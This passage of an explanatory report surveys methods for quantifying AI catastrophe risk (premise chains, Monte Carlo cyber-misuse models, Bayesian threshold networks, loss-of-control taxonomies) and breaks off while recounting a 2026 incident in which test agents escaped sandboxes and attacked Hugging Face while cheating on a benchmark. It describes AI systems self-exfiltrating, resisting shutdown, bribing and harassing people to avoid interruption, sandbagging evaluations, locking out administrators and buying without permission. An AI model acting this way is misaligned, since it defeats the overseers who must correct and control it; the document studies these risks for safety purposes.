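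The first premise's probability, 65% by 2070, also seems low now, given the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecasts. Treating that premise as certain and leaving the others unchanged gives about 8%.

### Do long chains bias the answer?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has criticised this style of argument as the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". People are reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so each extra premise lowers the total probability whether or not it adds real doubt. If someone never assigns a premise more than 90%, the total is at most about 35% for ten premises and 12% for twenty. People also find it hard to fully assume the earlier premises are true when they judge the next one, so they may count the same doubt twice. The conclusion could also be true even if one of the premises is false.

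Carlsmith accepts that these are all dangers but points out that using fewer premises is also risky, because a short argument can hide how many things have to happen, and some outcomes do require many conditions. A flaw in one way of estimating doesn't make another way better. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. A version phrased in terms of things going well gave about a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe.

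That check is weak evidence, as Carlsmith more or less says. The same person made all the estimates, tried to keep them consistent, and was by then used to thinking in terms of six premises. A better test would be to give the long version to some people and the short version to others.

Carlsmith agrees with the point about false premises. Someone might, for example, build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives that the second premise requires. If the individual numbers are right, the 5% is therefore a lower bound on the probability of this kind of catastrophe, and Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to cover the other routes. Carlsmith also saw reasons the estimate might be too high. The whole picture felt like "a very specific way things could go", and the people Carlsmith discussed it with most were already worried about it. There are reasons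 to suspect bias in both directions, and there is no good way to tell which bias is larger.

### From a probability to a sum of money

A catastrophe that either happens or doesn't needs only a probability. Many harms from AI would vary in size and happen more than once, so Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate how often a scenario starts, how likely it is to succeed and how much harm it does. Their method, developed mainly at the research organisation SaferAI, has six steps:

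1. Choose the scenarios, by combining types of attacker, target and attack. Their example lists for cyberattacks give 560 combinations, which they cut down using historical records, plausibility and the ways in which AI might help.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that an expert could estimate.
3. Estimate those quantities for attackers who use little or no AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do. In practice these are benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
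5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system that could do tasks up to a certain difficulty.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation.

For misuse, the second step gives a simple formula:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose 50 groups each make four attempts a year, one attempt in ten succeeds, and each success costs the victim $5 million. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI raises each of these four numbers by a fifth, the damage roughly doubles, although no single change would look alarming. A test that measured only the probability of success would miss most of that increase.

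The estimates without AI come from incident reports and past cases, and an expert in the field reviews them. To test whether reviewers were checking the estimates, Murray and colleagues gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that this reviewer was checking, but they tested only one, and spotting a falsified number is easier than knowing the correct one.

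In the fifth and most demanding step, experts imagine an AI system that reliably solves one benchmark task but usually fails at anything harder. They then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with that system is to succeed at a particular stage. They answer alone, discuss their answers with each other, and answer again. Each answer consists of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how sure the expert is that the truth lies between them. One scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

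The researchers fit a curve to each of these answers. For probabilities they use a Beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and can lean towards either end. For quantities such as the number of attempts they use a related curve, the PERT distribution, whose mean is (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6, where a is the lowest value, b the highest and m the most likely. If the most likely number of attempts is 4 but the curve runs from 1 to 25, the mean is 7. An expert who accepts that the number could be very high therefore raises the mean, even if their best guess stays the same.

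The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which calculates the result many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each time, the computer picks one expert, draws a value from each of that expert's curves, and works out the damage. Together the results show how likely the expected damage is to exceed, for example, $1 billion a year. Each run uses only one expert's answers, so it doesn't mix one person's view of the attackers with another's view of the defences, as the row-by-row average of Bostrom and Goertzel did.

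These curves describe how unsure the experts are about the average, not how much one year might differ from the next. If a scenario does little damage in most years and enormous damage in a rare one, the method probably underestimates it, and Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extremes separately. This is a serious gap for containment because the failures people fear most are of this kind.

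### Nine scenarios for cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, with attackers ranging from amateurs to states. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario. Recruiting enough people for the other eight would have been very expensive, so the researchers had language models play experts with invented careers and specialities.

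In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of 2025 increased the estimated damage. The estimates were much higher still for a hypothetical AI that could reliably do every task in the two benchmarks. AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. All four factors in the formula contributed to the increase in some scenarios, and none dominated. The estimates for the hypothetical AI are probably now more relevant than those for the 2025 AI.

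The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't go above 1. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. The simulated experts roughly matched the humans on probabilities but tended to expect smaller increases in the quantities, and so predicted less damage overall. They were also more confident in their answers, especially about very capable AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet, and publish them mainly so that experts can see where they disagree.

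It is hard to say how much the simulated experts add. In tests for the methodology paper, their answers stayed within 3.6 percentage points of each other when the researchers switched from one benchmark to a similar one. This shows that they are consistent, but a badly calibrated expert can be consistent too. Jackson and colleagues also raise the problem of circularity, since the method uses a language model to estimate the danger of language models. A capable enough system might have a stake in the estimate.

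Murray and colleagues believe their method would also work for loss of control, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks, where past attacks without AI provide a baseline. There is no such baseline for an AI system acting outside its boundary, because that scenario doesn't exist without AI. Experts would therefore have to estimate the whole risk, not just the increase due to AI.

### Has AI crossed a threshold?

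A regulator may only need to know whether a risk has become intolerable, not have a precise estimate of the expected damage. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a Bayesian network to determine this. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, each with a set of possible states, a probability for each state, and arrows from the variables that influence it. The last variable is the threshold, with states such as low, medium, high and intolerable.

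Murray and colleagues also combine their estimates with a Bayesian network, so the two proposals share much of their mathematics. The main difference is that Murray and colleagues follow an attack from start to finish, while the threshold network contains broader conditions, such as how easily people can get hold of a model and how well existing defences work.

The main attraction of a network is that new evidence changes every connected estimate. Suppose a network gives a 10% chance that AI has crossed the threshold, and a certain kind of incident is three times as likely if it has. After one such incident, the chance rises to 25%. The network also raises the probability of other causes that would explain the incident. An analyst can change one variable at a time to see which matters most, or enter a hypothetical future to see the resulting risk.

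Where data is scarce, experts supply the starting values, and the network can treat an expert's estimate as equivalent to a chosen number of past cases. If an expert estimates a 20% success rate and the analyst counts this as 50 cases, then ten successes in the next 20 real cases raise the estimate to 29%. If the analyst counts it as only five cases, the same evidence raises it to 44%. The chosen number determines how quickly new cases change the estimate, and it can matter as much as the expert's answer.

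The paper proposes a method and uses AI-assisted phishing to show how to choose variables and find evidence for them. It does not draw conclusions about any threshold. It also suggests ways to test a finished network. Experts could judge whether the network covers the whole problem and matches what they know about attacks. Researchers could compare the network's results with other measures of risk and check whether it would have predicted recent incidents from the information available beforehand.

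Even a network that passed every test would not determine where to set the threshold for intolerable risk. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this is a question for society, not statistics. The people who would suffer from an AI-enabled attack mostly don't control the technology, and public opinion may take a long time to change what companies do.

### Failures that come together

A September 2026 paper on the workshop that Jackson and colleagues held with 22 experts compared these two approaches and listed problems that neither has solved. One of the most serious is dependence between the quantities being estimated. Five quantities have ten pairs that might be related, and ten quantities have 45. Most current risk models assume that the quantities are independent, which is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at one stage of an attack is likely to be good at the others, because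 AI abilities tend to improve together.

If three barriers around an AI system each fail one time in ten, all three fail together one time in a thousand when their failures are independent, but one time in ten when the same weakness defeats them all. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence could therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of a hundred, even with a perfect estimate for each barrier.

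When a disaster can happen by alternative routes, such as Sotala's, ignoring a shared cause makes the total probability too high instead. An analyst therefore has to know which kind of structure dominates the scenario before adding a margin of safety to correct for dependence.

The methods deal with this to different degrees. Carlsmith estimates each premise assuming the earlier ones are true, and Murray and colleagues estimate each stage of an attack assuming the previous stages succeeded. But their model leaves out some obvious connections, such as the additional people who would presumably attempt an attack if AI made it more likely to succeed. Sampling one expert at a time doesn't fully solve the problem either, because an expert who underestimates AI at one stage probably underestimates it at the others, and the simulation draws each value separately.

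Murray and colleagues also identify one cause that could affect every scenario at once. Their estimates start from benchmark results, which may understate what a model can do, either because the testers didn't try hard enough to bring out its abilities or because the model deliberately did badly. They expect that this possibility, if added to the network, would outweigh every other uncertainty in it.

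Adding all the missing connections is impractical. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no influences needs 1,024 separate probabilities, and nobody has the data for them. Estimates of how quantities depend on one another would also be uncertain, possibly enough to cancel the benefit of including those dependencies. Standard Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, so they struggle to represent attackers and defenders adapting to each other.

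This is an argument for simpler models, and many of the workshop's participants doubted that the available data justified complicated ones. More detail can give a false sense of accuracy. Murray and colleagues also note that experts asked about a very narrow step may each imagine a different way of carrying it out, so their combined numbers might describe an attack that nobody had in mind. Experts may do better on the broader question of whether a state could break into a company, because they can draw on knowledge of how such attempts usually end.

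### Why a careful total can still be too low

Every method covers only the scenarios that someone chose. The workshop's participants thought many current estimates are therefore in effect lower bounds. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up breadth to get enough detail, and that their choice favoured attacks with historical precedents. They also say they set the probability of success by any unlisted route to zero to keep the calculation simple.

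A lower bound is still useful. If the total probability of the scenarios in the model is already higher than a regulator would tolerate, the missing scenarios don't matter, since they could only raise it. A lower bound is much less useful to a company that wants to show its system is safe. A total below the limit may only mean that the company hasn't thought of enough scenarios, and there are no agreed criteria for how many are enough.

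Leaving out scenarios makes the total too low only if the estimates for the remaining ones are about right. Baum and colleagues left out most routes to catastrophe but suspected their estimate was too high, because they had set three of its six factors to 1.

### No record to check against

An insurer can check a flood model against records of past floods, but no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues argue that nobody can show a model is valid without outcomes to compare it with, yet the purpose of the model is to prevent those outcomes.

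Researchers can test some parts of a risk model. In an uplift study, novices attempt a task with and without an AI system, and the difference shows how much the system helped. Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions for such studies in advance. They also point out that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and yearly figures don't change, something in the model is wrong. A rise in damage is weaker evidence that the model is right, because AI, defences and the number of attackers all change at once and any of them could have caused it. AI also improves so quickly that an uplift study may describe a system that few people still use.

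Other checks test only the model itself. If varying one input barely changes the final result, an error in that input probably doesn't matter. If the same few inputs matter most whichever experts supply the numbers, the model is at least stable. These checks take little effort and are worth doing, but a model can pass all of them and still omit the event that actually happens.

Participants also wanted researchers to list the assumptions and evidence behind each number. A new model or type of attack would then trigger a review of the affected assumptions. This can't prove an estimate right either, but it would make it much harder to keep using a number whose justification had disappeared, as happened to the 90% weight on Goertzel's view of containment.

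### Agreement on rankings

Jackson and colleagues argue that the models can be useful even if their totals are inaccurate. Two models might give very different estimates of yearly damage and still rank precautions in the same order by how much they would help. That ranking may be all that someone with a limited budget needs.

They therefore recommend using several models with different structures instead of looking for the best one. Agreement among the models should raise confidence in their shared conclusion, and where they disagree, the difference shows which assumption is responsible. Weather forecasters already combine models this way and get better results than from the raw forecasts.

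The comparison with the weather is only partly encouraging, because forecasters get new evidence every day and give more weight to models that have predicted well, which nobody can yet do for AI risk models. Models can also give the same result because they share a mistake. If every team uses the same benchmarks, consults the same small group of experts and assumes that barriers fail independently, they will all produce the same ranking, and it may be wrong.

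Rankings also don't suit every decision. They can help a company decide whether to spend its next million on monitoring or on access controls. A regulator judging whether the company has done enough must compare the remaining risk with a limit, and a ranking isn't sufficient for that. Rankings are easiest to justify when the models rest on different evidence and the decision is about what to do next.

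### Why experts don't converge

Models based on expert judgement also have to handle experts who disagree by far more than a factor of five. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a Forecasting Research Institute project that brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Eleven participants were concerned, all of them experts in relevant fields. The other eleven were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions.

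The participants spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, writing and talking to one another. At the start, the median concerned participant put the risk at 25% and the median sceptic at 0.1%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Not all of this small change was due to persuasion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said this was because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

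The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so lack of effort is a poor explanation for their continued disagreement. The groups were small and the organisers chose people who disagreed, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about experts in general. The lack of convergence is more informative, because several of the methods above rely on discussion to improve experts' estimates.

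Participants also looked for questions whose answers, by 2030, would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best, on containment, was whether evaluators would find AI systems with a set of autonomous abilities, including the ability to resist shutdown outside a controlled environment. Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, on average across both possible answers. Most of the disagreement must therefore come from something other than what AI will be able to do in the next few years.

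Some of the disagreement between the sceptics and the concerned group is about timing. When the questions covered the next thousand years and a wider range of severe harms, such as a large fall in population or very low well-being, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The groups also started from different assumptions. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while concerned participants thought of the large animals that died out after humans arrived and expected something similar when AI became much more capable than people.

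They also disagreed about what counts as evidence. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting. A more careful estimate of the fourth premise in Carlsmith's calculation therefore won't persuade someone who distrusts the whole form of argument. Both groups would, however, learn a lot from hearing that people they respected had changed their minds.

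When estimates are this far apart, the combined figure depends mostly on the formula used to combine them. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. The geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, is about 1.5%. Choosing between these two averages would change the result far more than eight weeks of discussion changed the estimates.

The gap may matter less for some decisions. Several sceptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die and a 25% chance. Most of the project's shorter-term questions will have answers in 2030, which should show whose forecasts of AI were better. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much accuracy on those questions should count in judging the same people's forecasts for 2100.

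## How are scenarios compared with one another?

Probability is a poor basis for choosing between scenarios when informed people's estimates of it differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Some researchers therefore leave likelihood out and compare scenarios by how much damage they would do, how hard they would be to stop, or which conditions would have to hold first. Stix and colleagues attempted this systematically in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, published in November 2025, which puts scenarios by different writers on a single chart. Several of the chart's most striking features result from their method.

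### From 130 works to twelve scenarios

Stix and colleagues found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in their search of 130 works. They counted only 12 as concrete, meaning that the ending was detailed enough for them to estimate its economic cost.

For half of the twelve, they found an existing estimate for the same event or a very similar one. For the others they did a rough calculation. In RAND's blackout vignette, for example, they assumed that 5% to 15% of electricity demand in the EU and the United States would go unmet for three months, and they priced each missing megawatt-hour at $10,000 to $15,000. The low estimate is 82 million megawatt-hours at $10,000, or about $820 billion. The high estimate is 246 million at $15,000, or about $3.7 trillion, and the average of the two is $2.26 trillion. (The appendix prints the low figure as $0.82 billion, but the average only works if it is $0.82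 trillion.)

The table lists all twelve scenarios. The last column shows each scenario's score, calculated with the formula used for the chart, on a scale from 0 (a cost of $1) to 100 (roughly the cost of human extinction).

| What happens | Outcome category | Estimated cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI runs illicit copies of itself and steals from financial systems | Cybersecurity incident | $3 billion | 64 |
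| An email assistant gradually makes people anxious and distrustful | Human manipulation | $6.32 billion a year | 66 |
| AI systems that run the power grid impose blackouts | Critical infrastructure | $2.26 trillion | 84 |
| A military AI misreads Chinese manoeuvres and starts an escalation | War | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
| A security AI locks administrators out | Critical infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | 89 |
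| An AI helps terrorist groups to release biological weapons | Engineered pandemic | $14.4 trillion | 89 |
| People have to shut down a runaway automated economy | Economic disruption | $16.7 trillion | 90 |
| An AI secretly prepares and releases a lethal virus | Engineered pandemic | $120 trillion | 96 |
| Humanity dies out (four scenarios) | Human extinction | $543.5 trillion each | 100 |

These scenarios come from only eight works. Three are from RAND's vignettes and three from a 2023 paper by Critch and Russell, so half of the chart depends on two pairs of writers. Two of Critch and Russell's scenarios seem to be different endings of the same story, about a "production web" of automated companies that people struggle to stop. In the best case, people shut it down and live through decades of economic dislocation, which scores 90 as an economic disruption. In the worst, humanity dies before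 it can organise a defence, which scores 100 as an extinction.

Stix and colleagues sorted scenarios by outcome because most had several overlapping causes that they couldn't separate consistently. This is understandable, but it makes some of the categories a little arbitrary. *AI 2027* is one of the four extinction scenarios, and in its worse ending the AI systems kill people with biological weapons. If they had classified scenarios by the event just before the ending, they would have grouped it with the engineered pandemics. They raise this possibility themselves, and warn that extinction may be slightly over-represented because its harm is so easy to quantify.

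The warning applies to the whole filter, which selects scenarios by whether their endings can be priced, not by how well their causes are explained. A detailed account of how elected officials lose influence over AI systems would fail if it ended in a loss of political freedom that nobody knows how to value. A scenario that said only that everyone dies, with no explanation, would pass. Stix and colleagues also excluded human disempowerment as too uncertain for their method, although many writers on AI risk regard it as the central danger.

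### One number for two axes

The chart's two axes are severity and persistence. Severity measures how many people a scenario affects and how badly. Persistence measures how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which involves both preventing the AI from taking further harmful actions and stopping the process it has already started. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, rather than standing the fallen ones up again.

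They use cost as a stand-in for severity, since disasters that hurt more people more seriously generally cost more. They also use it for persistence, citing evidence that longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions do more economic damage. The formula is the same for both axes:

score = 100 × log10(dollars) ÷ log10(5.5 × 10^14)

The denominator is the logarithm of $550 trillion, about 14.74. For $1.4 billion, the logarithm is 9.15, and 100 × 9.15 ÷ 14.74 gives a score of 62. For $30 billion, the logarithm is 10.48 and the score is 71. Every tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points.

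A logarithmic scale is sensible for costs this far apart, because on an ordinary scale seven of the twelve scenarios would sit in the bottom 4% of the chart. But it also makes large errors look small. The two estimates for the security AI differ twentyfold but are less than nine points apart on the hundred-point scale. Stix and colleagues' note on the formula gives $30 billion as the lowest cost on the chart, while their appendix lists scenarios at $3 billion and $6.32 billion. A tenfold discrepancy is easy to overlook because it moves a scenario by only seven points.

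The more serious problem is that they entered the same dollar estimate on both axes. Every scenario therefore has equal scores for severity and persistence, and all twelve lie on a diagonal line. The chart only ranks the scenarios by cost, so it can't show one that is severe but easy to stop, or mild but very hard to stop.

The email assistant would be a good candidate for the second description. People take years to notice its effect on them, yet its cost covers only one year of extra medical treatment for anxiety in the United States. Ten years at the same rate would bring the total to $63 billion and raise the score from 66 to 73 on both axes, though the harm in each year would be no worse.

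Stix and colleagues explain that the scenarios rarely give enough detail about persistence to price it separately. They acknowledge that severity and persistence can differ, but consider them nearly equivalent for the twelve scenarios on the chart. That is hard to check without a separate measure of persistence. Cost also includes things that their definition of persistence leaves out, such as repairing damage that remains after the event is over. Such repairs account for much of the cost of a hurricane, which they used to price the security AI scenario.

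Several of the cost estimates are deliberately low. For "decades" of economic dislocation, Stix and colleagues used the fall in world output during the first three years of the Great Depression, about 15%. Their figure for the war counts lost trade but not the direct costs of fighting. For biological weapons released simultaneously around the world, they used the cost of COVID-19. Three of the middle scenarios are less than a point apart, and nobody knows which estimate is furthest below the truth, so their order means very little.

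The error bars don't help much here. They show 50% confidence intervals, calculated with a standard formula for small samples. Most of these scenarios have only two estimates, in which case the interval runs exactly from one to the other. It shows how far apart the two estimates were, but not how far both might be from the real cost.

### Where the three classes come from

Stix and colleagues divide the chart into three classes. Deviation causes limited harm and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but eventually possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

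The line between Deviation and Bounded comes from the Strategic National Risk Assessment, which the US Department of Homeland Security led in 2011 to identify the gravest threats to the country. An earthquake, a flood or a cyberattack on physical infrastructure counted as a national event if it caused more than $100 million in direct losses. For a cyberattack on data, the threshold was $1 billion. Stix and colleagues used the higher figure, adjusted for inflation to about $1.4 billion, which corresponds to the score of 62 in the worked example. They chose an American standard because most writers set their scenarios in the United States.

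The lower threshold wouldn't have reclassified any of the twelve scenarios, but it could reclassify a real incident. A cyberattack on physical infrastructure that cost $500 million would be a national event by the department's standard but would fall below the threshold for Bounded.

The upper line represents existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Stix and colleagues found no numerical definition of this in the literature and say their boundary is only illustrative. The Bounded class, between the two lines, covers costs that differ by a factor of almost 400,000, so it includes both a $3 billion theft and a virus that kills at least two billion people. Stix and colleagues expect later research to divide the class further.

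Eight of the twelve scenarios are Bounded, four are Strict and none is a Deviation. From this, Stix and colleagues infer that people mostly use "loss of control" for harm above a certain level, and they exclude Deviation from the term. The inference is shaky because, by their own account, most of the works they reviewed don't use the phrase. They also selected works about the implications of future AI progress, including its threats, and people writing on that subject have little reason to invent a $10 million accident. Deviations have happened in practice. Besides the deleted production database, Stix and colleagues mention OpenAI's agent Operator, which bought something without asking when its user had told it only to find the cheapest option.

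Money is a particularly poor measure at the top of the chart. Stix and colleagues averaged two estimates of the cost of extinction. The first was the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, which would lose all its value if nobody were left. The second was $600 trillion, from the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner. He valued each life at $50,000, so his total implies a population of 12 billion. For the deadliest pandemic on the chart, Stix and colleagues also valued a life at $50,000 but assumed a population of 8 billion, which would put the cost of extinction at $400 trillion.

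That inconsistency changes the score by only about a point, but the value assigned to a life matters far more. US government agencies generally value a life at around $10 million or more when they weigh the benefits of a regulation. At $10 million, 55 million deaths would cost $550 trillion and reach the top of the scale, although more than 99% of humanity would still be alive. Neither valuation includes people who would never be born, although their lives account for much of what writers mean by humanity's long-term potential.

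Stix and colleagues suggest that later researchers could score the harm to each affected person's health from 0 to 1, or could measure well-being. Both methods would need considerable work before they suited AI scenarios. In Apollo Research's summary of the study, Stix and colleagues call the taxonomy "approximate rather than numerically sharp". They want it to help officials avoid overreacting to minor failures and underpreparing for serious ones. The three labels can probably do that even if the scores are unreliable, because officials can tell a deleted database from a pandemic without calculating a logarithmic score.

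### Sorting by whether people can recover

Gruetzemacher builds on this taxonomy in a May 2026 paper but doesn't estimate what the scenarios would cost. The scheme separates cases where regaining control is impossible from those where it is extremely costly, and divides the costly cases into adversarial and accidental ones.

An impossible case needn't end in extinction. Gruetzemacher says such futures could range from dystopias to the complete marginalisation of humanity, provided they are permanent. A world where people are alive and reasonably comfortable but can never regain control therefore fits easily into this scheme. On Stix and colleagues' chart, it should be near the maximum for persistence and lower for severity, but using the same cost estimate for both doesn't allow this.

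Adversarial and accidental scenarios each have their own two-by-two matrix. One axis in both is entrenchment, meaning how deeply AI is embedded in infrastructure. The other axis is the system's strategic capability in adversarial scenarios, and the speed and coupling of events in accidental ones. Coupling is tight when a change in one system quickly affects the others.

| | Low entrenchment | High entrenchment |
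|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, more capable | Self-exfiltration window | Rogue AI |
| Adversarial, less capable | Nuisance rogue | Swarm of replicating agents |
| Accidental, faster and more coupled | Cascade event | Emergent autonomous dynamics |
| Accidental, slower and less coupled | Sub-loss of control | Slow capture |

The self-exfiltration window is the short period after a capable system escapes but before it spreads to other machines. A rogue AI is also highly capable, but it has become embedded and is actively resisting people. The agents in a swarm are individually unsophisticated, but they copy themselves onto so many devices that people struggle to eradicate them. A nuisance rogue may resist shutdown, but it lacks the ability or access to be a serious containment problem.

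Among the accidental cases, a cascade event resembles a flash crash on a stock market, where automated systems react to one another faster than people can intervene. If the systems are also deeply embedded, their combined behaviour can look like a deliberate attack even though none of them has that goal. Gruetzemacher calls this emergent autonomous dynamics. Slow capture takes years, as organisations come to depend on AI, their staff lose skills and oversight weakens. The remaining box contains failures that people can still recover from easily, so they don't meet the definition of loss of control that Gruetzemacher adopts. They are close to what Stix and colleagues call Deviation.

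The matrices also have a problem when one axis combines two measurements. Gruetzemacher puts cascade events at the fast, highly coupled end of an axis, but describes them as spreading across loosely coupled systems. Evidently an event can be fast even when the systems involved are loosely coupled, and such an event has no clear position on a single axis for speed and coupling.

Finally, Gruetzemacher sorts incidents into three severity classes by how much disruption would be justified to stop them. Class 0 justifies only measures at a single facility, Class 1 justifies restrictions on infrastructure such as data centres and networks, and Class 2 justifies an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power. The threshold for each class should roughly match the damage that its restrictions would cause, so an incident's class depends partly on how well society could cope with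 the response. Better food reserves and backup power would lower the threshold for Class 2, even if the AI system were no more dangerous. This approach still requires someone to measure harm, from both the incident and the response.

That measurement should be separate from the difficulty of regaining control. For example, Gruetzemacher describes an agent in a data centre that spreads malware across global networks before people detect and terminate it. Stopping the agent is relatively easy, and the incident is only Class 0, but the damage could still be significant. Stix and colleagues would give that scenario the same score for severity and persistence.

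Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the boundaries between the classes are unclear and that the paper doesn't explain how to tell accidental cases from adversarial ones when detecting an incident. The second limitation is serious because the two kinds call for different responses, and one of the accidental cases looks like an attack.

### Comparing conditions instead of outcomes

A scheme based on outcomes is little help in assessing a system that hasn't yet done any harm. Whittlestone and Hobbs (2026), of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, offer an alternative in *Misalignment, incorrigibility, and empowerment*. According to Gruetzemacher's summary, they propose a new definition and a threat-modelling framework whose components are misalignment, corrigibility and empowerment. A corrigible system lets people correct it or switch it off, so the danger is a lack of corrigibility.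 Empowerment most naturally means a system's power to affect the world, whether people granted that power or the system acquired it.

An analyst can compare scenarios by which of the three conditions (misalignment, resistance to correction and power) are missing. A misaligned system that resists correction but has no access to anything important lacks only power, while a well-aligned agent that accepts correction and runs a power grid lacks the other two. If a catastrophe requires all three, the first system is closer to causing one, even though the second would do more damage if it failed.

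*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) makes a similar division, drawing on theories of human crime. Its three factors are a misaligned motive, the capability to cause harm and the ability to evade monitoring. Researchers can test a model for each factor separately to see which contributes most to the model's risk. The second factor covers what the model can do, whereas empowerment can also depend on what the model's owners have connected it to.

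Misalignment alone isn't enough to make people lose control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) explains that people could still control a misaligned system with adequate safety measures, although researchers dispute whether any measures would be adequate for a highly capable one. It also argues that a system perfectly aligned with its developer would remain controllable, but perhaps less so by its users. Who has control is therefore a separate question, which a list of conditions can easily obscure.

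Accidental cases are harder to fit into these frameworks. In a cascade event, every AI system might be doing what its user wants while the systems' combined behaviour harms everyone. A framework that requires misalignment can include such cases only if "misalignment" can describe the whole group of systems.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) allows for more kinds of failure than the criminological framework. It describes four aspects of control, including setting goals and the ability to sense, decide and intervene, and treats a failure in any one of them as at least a partial loss of control. In fault-tree terms, this is an OR gate, whereas the criminological framework uses an AND gate. An organisation that never worked out what it wanted from its AI would already have lost some control, even if the system were weak and obedient. This broader approach can catch problems earlier, but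 it will also include many ordinary management failures.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* ranks situations by warning signs, on a five-level scale. At the lowest level, Level 0, nobody has observed any indicators of loss of control in research, testing or production. A model's behavior in a laboratory can raise the level before there is any economic cost.

### The same scenario in different places

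Stix and colleagues and Gruetzemacher both classify Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI, but they differ on the most important distinction, which is whether people could regain control. Stix and colleagues count it as Strict loss of control, with a score of 100. Carlsmith's conclusion concerns the permanent disempowerment of humanity, but Carlsmith also calls extinction "one salient route" to it, and Stix and colleagues scored the scenario on the basis of extinction. Gruetzemacher uses Carlsmith's worst case to illustrate a rogue AI, which belongs among the adversarial cases where people can still regain control, though with extreme sacrifice.

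The two schemes differ mostly in which stage of the scenario they classify. Stix and colleagues classify the ending, when nobody is left to respond, so the scenario looks urgent because of what it would destroy. Gruetzemacher classifies the struggle before it, when drastic action might still work, and there the urgency comes from the possibly limited time to stop it.

RAND's security AI is less extreme. Stix and colleagues call it Bounded because people eventually recover. Gruetzemacher doesn't classify it, and it would be hard to label as adversarial or accidental because the AI resists shutdown but is unaware that it is undermining the services it was meant to protect. The conditions in Whittlestone and Hobbs's framework are easier to apply, because the system has the wrong goal, resists correction and has authority in every sector. An official who read only about the damage would see a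 disaster about as bad as a pandemic, but would miss what the conditions show, which is that people handed over the authority voluntarily.

The choice of scheme matters most for a system that has just escaped and hasn't done any damage. Such a system would be near the bottom of Stix and colleagues' chart if ranked by damage alone. Gruetzemacher considers this a high-urgency phase, because the system still depends on machines that people can identify but may soon spread beyond them.

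The lowest-scoring of the twelve scenarios is a similar case. In it, an AI runs illicit copies of itself, steals billions of dollars and uses some of the money to bribe people into approving its code. Anyone who tries to stop it loses their savings and is harassed online. Stix and colleagues based its score only on the stolen money, so it ranks below the email assistant that makes people anxious. Yet it is one of only two scenarios on the chart whose description includes an AI copying itself to other computers, and the harassment is meant to make the AI hard to interrupt. A separate score for persistence would probably have moved the scenario well up the chart.

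Stix and colleagues recognise that a scenario's ending can be a poor guide to what is happening now. They warn that some Deviations may be early signs of a much worse failure, and that people may not be able to tell when they lost control. In June 2026, Apollo Research published a threat map that traces pathways from the use of AI in AI research towards loss of control. Such a map can include an early step that has caused no harm so far, if somebody has worked out where it might lead.

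## Have real failures and tests matched the scenarios?

In 2026, AI systems under test got out of their sandboxes several times and reached other people's computers. None of these incidents ended like the scenarios on Stix and colleagues' chart, but they are the first substantial set of real cases that can be used to check how such scenarios begin. In the largest incident, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI staff had seen some of the signs about six weeks earlier.

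### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full abilities, it had turned off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox without open internet access, although the agent could get software packages from an internal service. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that the company never planned to release.

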